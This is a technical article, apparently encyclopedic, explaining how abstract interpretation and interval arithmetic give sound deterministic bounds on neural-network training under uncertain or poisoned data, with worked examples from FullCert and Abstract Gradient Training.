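# Training a model on every dataset in a bounded set: sound deterministic bounds by abstract interpretation

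## What it means to train on a set of datasets

Training on a set of datasets is a formal verification technique for analysing a machine-learning procedure when its exact training data is uncertain. Sensors add noise, annotators pick wrong labels, attackers plant records, and people ask companies to delete their data, so the recorded dataset is one of many that could have been used. Ordinary training produces one model from the recorded dataset. This technique runs the training procedure once over the whole set of possible datasets and returns a region of parameter values that provably contains the result of training on each of them. If all the models in that region give the same prediction for an input, then training on any dataset in the set would lead to that prediction.

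### Training as a function

A model is a formula $f(x, \theta)$ that turns an input $x$ into a prediction using adjustable numbers $\theta$, called its parameters. A dataset $D$ is a list of examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$. Training is a function $A$ that takes a dataset and returns parameters $\theta = A(D)$.

For neural networks, $A$ is nearly always some form of gradient descent. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the predictions lie from the labels. Its gradient points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest, so the procedure moves the parameters a small step the other way and repeats. A gradient over all the examples is expensive, so each step uses only a small group of them, a mini-batch $B$:

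$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \frac{\alpha}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i, \theta^{(t-1)}), y_i\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The forward pass computes the prediction. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The backward pass starts from the loss and applies the chain rule layer by layer in reverse to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight.

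Training is a function of the dataset only if everything else is fixed. Two runs on the same data usually end at different parameters, because the starting values and the order of the examples are random. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, therefore assume the same starting values, order of examples and settings, such as learning rate and number of steps, for every possible dataset. They note that these assumptions can be relaxed, but that doing so takes more computation and gives looser results. The guarantee therefore covers changes to the data under one random seed, but not a rerun with a new seed.

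### The reachable set and its bounds

Now replace the single dataset by a set. The nominal dataset $D$ is the one actually in hand. A perturbation model $\mathcal{T}$ is a rule for which changes to the data are allowed, and $\mathcal{T}(D)$ is the set of all datasets that the rule permits. Training each of them would give the reachable set:

$$R = \{A(D') : D' \in \mathcal{T}(D)\}$$

For example, let the model be $f(x, \theta) = \theta x$, with one training example whose input is 1 and whose label $y$ is recorded as 2.5 but could be anything from 2 to 3. With squared error, a start at $\theta = 0$ and a learning rate of 1/4, each step replaces $\theta$ by $\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - y)$. The parameter is $y/2$ after one step and $3y/4$ after two. After two steps, the recorded label gives 1.875, and the reachable set is the interval from 1.5 to 2.25.

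Nobody can write down $R$ like this for a real network. In practice, the aim is to find bounds on the parameters, usually a lower value $\theta_L$ and an upper value $\theta_U$ for each one, such that every member of $R$ lies between them. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "valid parameter-space bound", and *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (2026) calls it a "parameter envelope". *Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) borrows from database theory and refers to possible datasets and possible models.

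Why not simply train on every dataset? Take 1,000 examples in two classes and suppose that up to 10 labels may be wrong. The number of possible datasets is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{10} \binom{1000}{k} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{23}$$

Training a model on each of these datasets would take more than eight billion years at a million models per second. The number of datasets is the same if up to 10 of the 1,000 points may be missing, which is the example Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) use in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*. Their toy dataset of 13 points, of which up to two may be missing, already requires training 92 trees. One of their experiments on handwritten digits involved about $10^{432}$ datasets.

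Real-valued noise makes it impossible to train on every possible dataset one by one, since a temperature that may be off by up to a tenth of a degree has infinitely many possible values. Using only the two extremes of each reading still gives about $10^{301}$ combinations for a thousand readings. Even training on all of those could miss the most extreme parameters, which need not come from the most extreme data.

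Sampling some of the datasets, or searching for a damaging one, is feasible but proves nothing about the rest. A search can miss harmful changes even in the better-studied case of changes to a single test image. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues give an example in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*. A gradient-based search, with 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, found no change that made a network misclassify an image of the digit "eight". An exhaustive search then found a change within the same limit that made the network predict "two".

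### Sound, complete, deterministic

A method is sound if it never declares a false guarantee, and complete if it finds every true one. For parameter bounds, soundness means that the bounds contain the whole reachable set. Bounds from minus infinity to plus infinity are sound for any training procedure but useless, so a good method must also keep the over-approximation small. The over-approximation is the set of values inside the bounds that no possible dataset can produce.

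The methods for training give up completeness. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) point out in *FullCert* that complete verification is NP-complete even for one trained network and one test input, so no known algorithm solves all cases efficiently, and training adds many forward and backward passes. A sound but incomplete method returns either "guaranteed" or "don't know". A prediction that gets "don't know" may still be stable, with bounds too loose to prove it. Sosnin and colleagues reserve "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete, and call sound but incomplete methods "certification", though others use the terms less consistently.

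The soundness proofs hold for exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that their PyTorch implementation does not use sound floating-point arithmetic. They expect the effect of rounding to be negligible, which is plausible but unproven.

A guarantee is deterministic if it holds with certainty for every dataset in $\mathcal{T}(D)$. Much of the other work on corrupted training data gives guarantees that hold with high probability, typically by adding random noise or by training many models on random subsamples. BagFlip, which Lorenz and colleagues use for comparison, trains 1,000 models for one task, and there is still a small chance that its guarantee is wrong. A deterministic bound also applies to the model as trained, whereas BagFlip replaces that model with an ensemble that makes different predictions.

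Deterministic parameter bounds can also be used to derive probabilistic guarantees. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) bounds how much worse a training procedure will do on fresh data than on its training data. It starts from deterministic bounds on how the trained parameters can change when some training examples change. The final guarantee concerns the unknown distribution behind the data, which a single sample may not represent well, so it holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the sample, for a small $\delta$ chosen in advance.

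### Abstract interpretation

The methods for computing such bounds come from program analysis and are much older than their use on training. Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, gave a general theory for reasoning about all executions of a program without running each one. A typical use is to prove that a program never divides by zero, whatever its input. The analysis tracks a coarse description of the values a variable might take, such as "between 1 and 10", rather than its exact values. If the description of the divisor excludes zero, the proof is done. Otherwise, the program may be faulty or the description may be too coarse.

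Patrick Cousot explains in his overview page *Abstract Interpretation* (last updated in 2008) why false alarms are unavoidable in general. Program proofs are undecidable, so an automatic tool must sometimes fail to terminate, miss real errors or report errors that do not exist, and sound analysers accept these false alarms.

An abstract domain is the family of shapes that the analysis uses to stand for sets of values. Intervals were the first infinite one; others are polyhedra and zonotopes, which are polytopes built from shared sources of error. Formally, as Zhu and colleagues set it out, a domain comes with two functions. Abstraction $\alpha$ turns a set $S$ of concrete values into a shape, and concretisation $\gamma$ turns a shape back into the set of all values that it covers. The requirement is

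$$\gamma(\alpha(S)) \supseteq S$$

so that a shape may cover too much but never too little. If a measurement is 1, 2.5 or 4, its interval is $[1, 4]$, which also covers 3.

An abstract transformer $G$ is the version of an ordinary operation $g$ that works on shapes. It is sound if, for every shape $U$ and every value $u$ in $U$, the result $g(u)$ lies in $G(U)$.

The whole approach relies on the fact that composing sound transformers gives another sound transformer. Suppose $G_1$ and $G_2$ are sound versions of $g_1$ and $g_2$, and take any $u$ in $U$. Then $g_1(u)$ lies in $G_1(U)$, so $g_2(g_1(u))$ lies in $G_2(G_1(U))$ because $G_2$ is sound. The same argument extends to any finite number of operations, so we can prove soundness for a long program by checking each elementary operation once.

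Training is such a program. It takes a dataset and computes a list of parameters using additions, multiplications and a few simple functions. Lorenz and colleagues unroll it into a long chain of layer operations, loss computations, gradients and updates, and supply an abstract version of each. Training is in one respect easier to analyze than the programs for which the theory was developed. SGD runs for a number of steps fixed in advance, so the analysis can follow each step and doesn't need the special techniques that make it stop when a loop may run for an unknown time.

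### Arithmetic with intervals

With intervals as the domain, the elementary operations are short. For two intervals $[a, b]$ and $[c, d]$:

- Addition adds the matching ends: $[1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]$.
- Subtraction takes the opposite ends, since the smallest difference comes from the smallest first number and the largest second one: $[1, 2] - [3, 5] = [-4, -1]$.
- Multiplication forms the four products of the ends and keeps the smallest and the largest: $[-1, 2] \times [3, 5]$ has the products $-3$, $-5$, $6$ and $10$, and so equals $[-5, 10]$.

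The output bounds of a function that never decreases, such as ReLU, are its values at the two ends of the input interval. Passing lower and upper bounds through a computation this way, one operation at a time, is called interval bound propagation (IBP).

Applied to the one-parameter model from before, the label is now the interval $[2, 3]$. In the first step, $\theta - y$ is $0 - [2, 3] = [-3, -2]$, half of that is $[-1.5, -1]$, and subtracting it from 0 gives $[1, 1.5]$. This is exactly the reachable set. In the second step, $\theta - y$ is $[1, 1.5] - [2, 3] = [-2, -0.5]$, half of that is $[-1, -0.25]$, and the new parameter is

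$$[1, 1.5] - [-1, -0.25] = [1.25, 2.5]$$

The true range was 1.5 to 2.25. The bounds contain it, as they must, but are loose at both ends because $\theta$ occurs twice in the update and interval arithmetic doesn't track that both occurrences are the same number. The lower bound of 1.25, for example, would require $\theta$ to be 1 in one place and 1.5 in the other, which no dataset can produce.

The example also illustrates incompleteness. The bounds prove that the trained parameter is below 3, but they don't prove that it is below 2.4, which is also true.

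### A different thing with a similar name

"Certified training" usually has a different, older meaning: training a network to resist changes to its input at test time, such as a few altered pixels. In the standard example, Gowal and colleagues put a small box around each training image and propagate the box through the network with IBP to obtain the worst outputs that any image in the box could cause. They then minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss on those worst outputs. On the MNIST digits, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, this reduced the share of test images without a guarantee to 8.05%, from 19.32% for the best earlier result.

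But the weights in that procedure are ordinary numbers. It treats the training data as exact and produces a single network, with a guarantee that covers inputs near a given test input. If one training label were different, training would produce a different network, which the guarantee does not cover. The boxes also push training towards weights that give tight bounds. When a model is trained on a set of datasets, the bounds describe the training run and need not influence it. The weights become intervals after the first step, so every layer has to multiply one interval by another, which test-time methods with fixed weights don't have to do.

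### Who developed it

This work began with decision trees, which Drews and colleagues chose for their 2019 tool Antidote partly because the usual algorithms for learning them involve no randomness. Meyer and colleagues later used interval arithmetic to bound linear regression under wrong labels. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues also covered errors in the features, using zonotopes instead of intervals.

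Bounding the training of neural networks required other techniques first. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker trace these from methods for checking trained networks, to networks whose weights are intervals (2020), to bounds on gradients (2022), which made it feasible to bound a training step. Two groups did this in 2024. Lorenz and colleagues, at CISPA in Saarbrücken and at Oxford, introduced FullCert, and Sosnin and colleagues, mainly at Imperial College London and ETH Zurich, introduced the first version of Abstract Gradient Training (AGT). The 2025 version of AGT covers data poisoning, deletion requests and privacy in one framework, and the generalisation bounds of 2026 build on it.

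## Stating which datasets are possible

Every guarantee from this technique has the form "if the true dataset lies in $\mathcal{T}(D)$, then the prediction is the same". The user has to define $\mathcal{T}(D)$ by writing down a perturbation model before computing anything. The published methods include several ready-made perturbation models, each suited to a different kind of doubt about the data.

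### Small errors in every value

The simplest rule lets every feature of every training point be off by up to a fixed radius $\epsilon$, and leaves the labels as recorded. FullCert uses this one:

$$\mathcal{T}(D) = \{D' : |x'_{ij} - x_{ij}| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every example } i \text{ and feature } j\}$$

It suits measurement noise. If all the inputs come from thermometers accurate to a tenth of a degree, then $\epsilon = 0.1$.

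The radii that give useful results are tiny, because all the values can err at once, each in the most harmful direction. Lorenz and colleagues used 0.001 on Two-Moons, a toy dataset of two interleaving half circles, and 0.0001 on images of handwritten ones and sevens. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one grey level of an 8-bit image is about 0.004, so a radius of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of a grey level, which is less than the rounding error from storing the image. Lorenz and colleagues call control over every input a worst-case assumption and suggest restricting the changes to a subset of the data.

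This rule limits the size of each change (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), but not the number of changes. Other methods, such as BagFlip, limit the number of changed entries (the $\ell_0$ "norm"), but not the size of each change. Neither guarantee implies the other. Flipping one pixel from black to white exceeds any small limit on size, while an invisible shift of a whole image changes hundreds of entries and exceeds any small limit on number. When Lorenz and colleagues compared FullCert with BagFlip, each method worked under its own rule but not under the other's.

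### Changes to at most n points

Often most of the data is fine and a few points are wrong, but nobody knows which. For this case AGT has a rule with a count $n$ as well as a radius. Sosnin and colleagues write it as

$$\|x_i - x'_i\|_p \le \epsilon, \quad \|y_i - y'_i\|_q \le \nu \quad \text{for } i \in I, \qquad |I| \le n$$

where $I$ is any set of at most $n$ examples and all the others stay as they are. The radius $\epsilon$ limits the change to the features, $\nu$ limits the change to the label, and $p$ and $q$ say how to measure the distances. With $n$ equal to the size of the dataset, $p = \infty$ and $\nu = 0$, this is the FullCert rule again.

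When the rule uses any other distance, the interval version of AGT replaces the permitted set with a box that contains it. This is sound but can enlarge the set a lot. If the rule limits Euclidean distance, for example, the corners of the box around a 784-pixel image are 28 times as far from the original as the rule permits.

Setting $\epsilon = 0$ allows only label changes, which suits mistakes by careless annotators. In classification, $q = 0$ and $\nu = 1$ let up to $n$ labels flip. In regression, $\nu$ is the largest error allowed in a target value. Sosnin and colleagues, for example, allowed for errors of up to 0.01 in 300 labels when they fine-tuned a network that predicts steering angles. A flip moves a label across its whole range, so allowing for even a few flips widens the bounds a lot. In their toy classifier, five possible flips widened the bounds about as much as small feature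 changes to 200 points. In regression, a label error has less effect than a feature error of the same size, because the label enters only the backward pass.

Two further rules change which points are in the dataset. Removal covers every dataset that remains after deleting a set $S$ of up to $n$ points:

$$D' = D \setminus S, \qquad |S| \le n$$

A hospital could use this if it expects at most 20 patients to withdraw consent but can't predict who they will be. Replacement also adds as many new points as it removes, with no limit on what they contain:

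$$D' = (D \setminus S) \cup S', \qquad |S| = |S'| \le n$$

This rule describes an attacker who controls $n$ user accounts. With $n = 1$, it also describes the comparison behind differential privacy, which limits how much an output can reveal about any one person's record. An arbitrary point can have an arbitrarily large gradient, so AGT has to clip gradients under this rule. The 2024 version of AGT lets an attacker add points without removing any, which fits open data collection better.

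Raising $n$, $\epsilon$ or $\nu$ always gives a set that contains the old one. Replacing up to $n$ points covers every bounded change to up to $n$ points, including label flips. Sosnin and colleagues state that replacement also generalises removal, but the formulas, read literally, don't support this, because removal shrinks the dataset while replacement keeps its size.

The bounds that AGT computes for replacement do cover removal as well, provided that retraining after the removal clips gradients in the same way. After a removal, the update uses the average gradient of the remaining points. Replacing the removed points with ones whose gradients equal that average would give the same update, and the replacement bounds allow for any gradient within the clipping limit.

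### Missing and imprecise entries

When a table has gaps, the user knows which entries are in doubt and doesn't need a count. Zhu and colleagues replace each gap by the range of values that the feature can take. If both columns of a small table run from 0 to 10, then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & ? \\ 1 & 6 \\ ? & 9 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{becomes} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 3 & [0, 10] \\ 1 & 6 \\ [0, 10] & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

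Missing labels work the same way, and an imprecise reading becomes the recorded value plus or minus its error.

A full range is safe but wide. Zhu and colleagues also describe a narrower option: fill each gap with several imputation methods and use the range from the lowest estimate to the highest. If three methods give 4, 5 and 7, the entry becomes $[4, 7]$. This needs the stronger assumption that the true value lies within that range. If the sickest patients skip a test, every method that learns from the other patients may give an estimate that is too low.

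Separate ranges also treat the errors as independent. Zhu and colleagues mention a dataset in which nobody is sure what one code in a "race" column means. The code has the same meaning in every row, but separate ranges let it differ from row to row. The resulting set still contains every possible dataset, so the guarantee remains sound, but it also contains many impossible ones. Zonotopes can represent such shared errors.

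### Constraints that tie values together

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *MIBP-Cert*, accept a much wider class of rules:

$$\mathcal{T}(D) = \{D' : x'_i \in \mathcal{X},\ y'_i \in \mathcal{Y},\ \mathcal{C}(D, D')\}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{Y}$ are the sets of valid inputs and labels. The condition $\mathcal{C}$ can combine linear, bilinear, logical and integer constraints on the original and changed data, because the method passes them to a mixed-integer solver.

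A box, which limits each entry separately, can express some of the examples. "Values can only have been under-reported" is a one-sided range, and "points of class $c$ are correct" is a range of width zero for those points. A box fails when the permitted value of one entry depends on another. It can't express "at most three of these features are wrong", because a box that lets each feature change also lets them all change at once. It also can't express "all readings share one unknown offset of up to 0.1", which takes a single extra variable in $\mathcal{C}$.

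Categories are the most common case. A survey question with five possible answers usually enters a model as five numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. If the answer is missing, there are five possibilities. The smallest box around them lets each number range from 0 to 1 independently, so it includes a respondent who gave all five answers and one who gave none. MIBP-Cert requires each number to be 0 or 1 and the five to add up to 1.

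Lorenz and colleagues tried this on a health survey of 714 adults over 50, with 14 categorical features. They could guarantee 98.6% of the test predictions when missing answers on mental health were the only uncertainty, and 95.8% when missing answers in all the features were included. When they assumed that people may have rated their mental health one step too high, so that each rating above the lowest could mean either itself or the next worse one, the share fell to 91.5%. In this survey, a modest reporting bias reduced the share of guaranteed predictions more than all the missing answers together. A guaranteed prediction can still be wrong, and even with the data taken as accurate, the model was right for only 56.3% of the test respondents.

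### What has to stay fixed

The perturbation model covers only the data. AGT assumes that the order, initial parameters and settings (hyperparameters) are fixed, but they needn't be secret. The attacker in the analysis by Sosnin and colleagues knows all of them but can't alter them.

Ordinary training pipelines break these assumptions easily, because many choices that look like settings are computed from the data.

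Early stopping, for example, ends training when the loss on a validation set stops improving, so the number of steps depends on the model, and through the model on the uncertain training data. This is true even if the validation set is clean. If the recorded data leads to a stop after 40 steps and another possible dataset to a stop after 55, the bounds for step 40 may not contain the second model. The user can avoid this by fixing the number of steps in advance. AGT also has valid bounds at every step, so a box around the bounds for all the steps at which training might stop would be sound, though wider. The same approach works for a learning rate chosen by cross-validation if the user computes bounds for each candidate and encloses them all in one box.

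Normalisation is a bigger problem because it can turn one changed point into a change to the whole dataset. Suppose a feature's recorded values run from 0 to 100 and the pipeline divides them by their maximum. If one entry is wrong and should be 1,000, then a value of 50 should become 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the other rows should be rescaled in the same way. A guarantee for $n = 1$ computed on the normalised data doesn't cover this. The scaling constants should come from trusted data or from the known limits of the feature. Otherwise, the analysis has to treat normalisation as the first step of training and bound its effect too.

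Preprocessing adds no uncertainty if it uses only the trusted part of the data. In one test of label flips, Sosnin and colleagues first used principal component analysis to compress each image of a digit to 32 numbers. That method doesn't use the labels, so flipping them doesn't change the result. If the pixels were uncertain, the compression would be uncertain too.

The analysis can start from a pretrained model's exact parameters if the model's training data is trusted. Otherwise, the initial parameters are uncertain, and the analysis has to start from an interval around them.

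Because the order is fixed, AGT's formulas model the removal of a point by shrinking its batch and leaving all the other batches unchanged. Retraining on the shortened file would normally reshuffle the examples into different batches, even with the same random seed, and the guarantee would not cover the resulting model. A company that wants to rely on the guarantee after a deletion request has to keep the original assignment of examples to batches.

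### n per batch and n per dataset

AGT processes one batch at a time. A parameter's interval does not record how many changed points were needed to reach its endpoints, so the remaining part of the budget of $n$ is unknown at the next batch. With intervals, AGT therefore allows for $n$ changed points in every batch.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples in 100 batches of 100, with $n = 5$. The computed bounds allow for five changed points in each batch, or 500 in total. Sosnin and colleagues claim a guarantee for only five changed points in the whole dataset, because six could all fall in the same batch, which the bounds don't allow for. The claim is sound but conservative, since the bounds also cover 500 changes spread five to a batch. Similarly, in the experiments, a guarantee against an attack on "10% of each batch", with batches of 6,000, covers 600 changed points in the whole dataset,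 however many batches there are.

If the errors fall at random, the bounds can cover more of them, but the guarantee is no longer deterministic. Sosnin and colleagues suggest this for attackers who don't know the order of the data, using a statistical bound on how many bad points land in any one batch. In the example above, suppose that 100 labels are wrong and scattered at random, and that the batches are the same in every pass through the data. With a probability of at least about 95%, no batch contains more than five wrong labels, so the bounds for $n = 5$ cover all 100.

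The difference disappears if every batch is the whole dataset. MIBP-Cert, which also bounds one step at a time, supports limits on the number of changes only in that setting. For smaller batches, a mixed-integer program over the entire training run can enforce a true limit for the dataset, but it requires much more computation.

### Justifying the radius or the count

For sensors, Zhu and colleagues suggest taking the error from the manufacturer or from repeated measurements and calibration. Such figures are often statistical, so a radius taken straight from a data sheet may be much too small, because the radius in the perturbation model must bound the error of every reading at once. If errors follow a normal distribution, 99.7% of readings lie within three standard deviations, but the chance that all of 1,000 independent readings do so is only about 7%. The chance that they all lie within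 five standard deviations is over 99.9%.

The usual evidence for labels is an audit. Suppose experts check 500 randomly chosen labels out of 10,000 and find five errors. The best estimate is 1%, or 100 wrong labels, but the 95% upper confidence limit is about 2.1%, so $n$ should be about 210. The 5% chance that even this is too low also applies to any guarantee that uses it.

No such statistics exist for attacks, because attackers choose how much to corrupt. The count has to be based on access instead, such as how many records came from outside or how many accounts one person could plausibly control. It helps to treat only the less trusted part of the data as possibly corrupted. In an experiment on retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues assumed that only the images of one rare disease, added during fine-tuning, might be corrupted. The count is easier for deletion requests, since a company can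 compare the requests it has received with the $n$ it planned for.

A user who can't justify any single number can compute the bounds for a range of values and report where the guarantee fails. In the retinal experiment, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning until about 600 of the 3,000 disease images in each batch could have wrong labels. Readers can compare that figure with their own estimate of the labeling error rate.

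If the true dataset lies outside the set, the guarantee does not cover the model it would have produced. That model may well agree with the others, since the computed bounds are wider than the reachable set, but there is no proof that it does. One sensor unplugged for a day can be enough to put the true dataset outside the set, even if every other reading is within the allowed radius. Some errors cannot be expressed in most of these rules. For example, if a survey never reached people without a telephone, correcting the existing rows will not add them.

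## Computing a training step with intervals

After the user chooses a perturbation model, the method computes bounds by running gradient descent with an interval in place of every number that could differ between possible datasets. One step has five parts: a forward pass for each example in the batch, the derivative of the loss at the network's output, a backward pass, the average of the gradients over the batch, and the parameter update. Ordinary interval arithmetic handles most of this, but the average needs its own rules because the limit of $n$ changed points is applied there.

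In the first step, the parameters have their exact starting values, so all the uncertainty comes from the current batch. From the second step on, the parameters are intervals too. Even an unmodified example then has an interval for its gradient, because modifications to earlier batches may have changed the parameters.

### The forward pass

With weight matrix $W^{(k)}$ and constant vector $b^{(k)}$, layer $k$ takes the previous layer's output $z^{(k-1)}$ and computes

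$$\hat z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} z^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad z^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\hat z^{(k)}\big)$$

The last layer has no ReLU. In the interval version, every symbol stands for a lower and an upper bound. The input $z^{(0)}$ is $[x - \epsilon, x + \epsilon]$ if the features may be off by up to $\epsilon$, and has zero width if they are exact.

The slow operation is multiplying two interval matrices. The exact product of two single intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. For $[1, 3]$ and $[-1, 2]$, these are $-1$, $2$, $-3$ and $6$, so the range is $[-3, 6]$. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many such terms, and each term requires comparing four products before it can be added. Fast matrix-multiplication routines only multiply and add, so they can't make these comparisons.

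Lorenz and colleagues therefore use a method that Siegfried Rump published in 1999, for both fully connected and convolutional layers. It describes each interval by its centre $m$ and its radius $r$, which is half the width. Any number in the interval $A$ is $m_A + s$ with $|s| \le r_A$, and any number in $B$ is $m_B + t$ with $|t| \le r_B$. Their product is

$$m_A m_B + m_A t + s\, m_B + s\, t$$

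The first term is fixed, and the other three together are at most $|m_A| r_B + r_A |m_B| + r_A r_B$ in size. This gives Rump's formula for the product $C$:

$$m_C = m_A m_B, \qquad r_C = (|m_A| + r_A)\, r_B + r_A |m_B|$$

The same formula works when $A$ and $B$ are matrices, and it needs only three ordinary matrix products.

Rump's formula can give an interval wider than the exact range. For example, $[1, 3]$ and $[-1, 2]$ have centres 2 and 0.5 and radii 1 and 1.5. The formula gives their product a centre of $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ and a radius of $3 \times 1.5 + 1 \times 0.5 = 5$, so the result is $[-4, 6]$, while the exact range is $[-3, 6]$. The formula always centres the result on the product of the two centres, but the exact range here is centred on 1.5. The smallest interval centred on 1 that covers the exact range is $[-4, 6]$.

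ReLU acts on each end separately, so $[-3, 6]$ becomes $[0, 6]$.

A network with one hidden neuron shows how these operations combine. Let $f(x) = v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, and suppose that after some training steps $w$ lies in $[1, 3]$ and $v$ in $[1, 2]$, while the input $x$ lies in $[-1, 2]$. (Real perturbations are much smaller.) Then $wx$ lies in $[-3, 6]$, the neuron's output in $[0, 6]$, and the network's output in $[0, 12]$.

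The slack in Rump's formula does no harm in the first layer of this network, because ReLU cuts off everything below zero. But in the second layer, the formula turns $[1, 2] \times [0, 6]$ into $[-3, 12]$, which includes negative outputs that the network can't produce. ReLU often produces intervals that start at zero, so this kind of slack is common.

### The derivative of the loss

The backward pass starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output $\hat y$. For the squared error $(\hat y - y)^2$ this is $2(\hat y - y)$. If the label may be off by up to $\nu$, interval subtraction gives

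$$\big[\, 2(\hat y_L - y - \nu),\ 2(\hat y_U - y + \nu) \,\big]$$

In the one-neuron network, with an exact label of 4, the derivative lies in $[-8, 16]$.

Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss instead. The network has one raw output $z_c$ for each class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $z_c$ is $p_c - y_c$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Bounding the derivative therefore only requires bounding the probabilities.

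A naive lower bound divides the smallest possible numerator by the largest possible denominator, and a naive upper bound does the reverse:

$$\left[\ \frac{e^{z_c^L}}{\sum_i e^{z_i^U}},\ \ \frac{e^{z_c^U}}{\sum_i e^{z_i^L}}\ \right]$$

These bounds are sound but loose, because $z_c$ occurs in both the numerator and the denominator, and the formula gives it a different value in each. With two classes whose raw outputs both lie in $[0, 2]$, the naive bounds on each probability are 0.07 and 3.69, although no probability can exceed 1.

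Lorenz and colleagues derive better bounds from the fact that $p_c$ rises with $z_c$ and falls with every other output. It is therefore smallest when $z_c$ is at its lower end and all the others are at their upper ends, and largest in the opposite case:

$$\left[\ \frac{e^{z_c^L}}{e^{z_c^L} + \sum_{i \ne c} e^{z_i^U}},\ \ \frac{e^{z_c^U}}{e^{z_c^U} + \sum_{i \ne c} e^{z_i^L}}\ \right]$$

In the example this gives $[0.12, 0.88]$. Outputs within their intervals reach both ends, so the interval for a single probability can't be any narrower. Together, the two classes' intervals are still too wide, because they include the case where both probabilities are 0.88, even though the two must add up to 1. Sosnin and colleagues use an equivalent formula in the 2025 version of AGT. Read literally, the formula in their 2024 paper is the naive one, so anyone implementing the method should use the later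 version.

Wide intervals also cause numerical problems. In single precision, $e^z$ overflows for $z$ above about 88 and becomes zero below about $-104$. Ordinary software avoids this by subtracting the largest output from every output, which leaves the fractions unchanged. The two interval bounds contain very different numbers, so one shift may not suit both. Lorenz and colleagues subtract a separate maximum for each bound.

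With only two classes, a network can have a single output $z$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ converts to the probability of class 1. The derivative is $\sigma(z) - y$. It increases with $z$, so its bounds are its values at the two ends of the interval for $z$. If the probability lies in $[0.6, 0.7]$ and the label is 1, the derivative lies in $[-0.4, -0.3]$. If the label could also be 0, the interval grows to $[-0.4, 0.7]$. A possible label flip always widens the interval by 1, however tight the bounds on the rest of the network are.

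With more than two classes, flipping a label can raise or lower the derivative for every class that the label might be confused with. Sosnin and colleagues point out that if annotators only mix up certain classes, it is enough to widen the entries for those classes.

The hinge loss is $\max(0, 1 - y\hat y)$, with labels $-1$ and $1$. Its derivative with respect to $\hat y$ is $-y$ when $y\hat y$ is below 1 and 0 when it is above 1. For a label of 1, the derivative is $-1$ if the whole output interval lies below 1, 0 if it lies above 1, and the interval $[-1, 0]$ if it contains 1.

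### The backward pass

The chain rule now runs from the last layer to the first. For each layer it uses three formulas:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat z^{(k)}} = \mathrm{ReLU}'\big(\hat z^{(k)}\big) \circ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z^{(k)}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W^{(k)}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat z^{(k)}} \big(z^{(k-1)}\big)^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z^{(k-1)}} = \big(W^{(k)}\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat z^{(k)}}$$

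The circle means multiplication entry by entry. The first formula passes the derivative back through the ReLU, the second gives the gradient for the weights, and the third passes the derivative on to the layer below. The gradient for the constant vector $b^{(k)}$ equals the derivative with respect to $\hat z^{(k)}$.

All of these are products, so the interval version uses the same multiplication rules as before, with the intervals for $\hat z^{(k)}$ and $z^{(k-1)}$ saved from the forward pass. The slope of ReLU is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones, so its interval is exactly 0 or exactly 1 if the sign of $\hat z$ is certain, and $[0, 1]$ otherwise.

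In the one-neuron network, the derivative at the output was $[-8, 16]$. The gradient for $v$ is this times the neuron's output:

$$[-8, 16] \times [0, 6] = [-48, 96]$$

To reach $w$, the derivative has to pass through $v$, the ReLU and the input:

$$[-8, 16] \times [1, 2] \times [0, 1] \times [-1, 2] = [-32, 64]$$

The true range of the gradient for $w$ is $[-8, 64]$. The computed upper bound is exact, but the computed lower bound, $-32$, is four times too large in magnitude. To get a gradient of $-32$, the input would need one value in the forward pass and another in the backward pass. Interval arithmetic allows this because the backward pass reuses the inputs, weights and neuron outputs from the forward pass, and each use is treated as a separate unknown.

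### Linear bounds for the forward pass

The forward pass can lose precision in a similar way when several neurons depend on the same input. Suppose $x$ lies in $[0, 1]$, two neurons compute $x + 1$ and $x$, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 1, but IBP gives $[1, 2] - [0, 1] = [0, 2]$.

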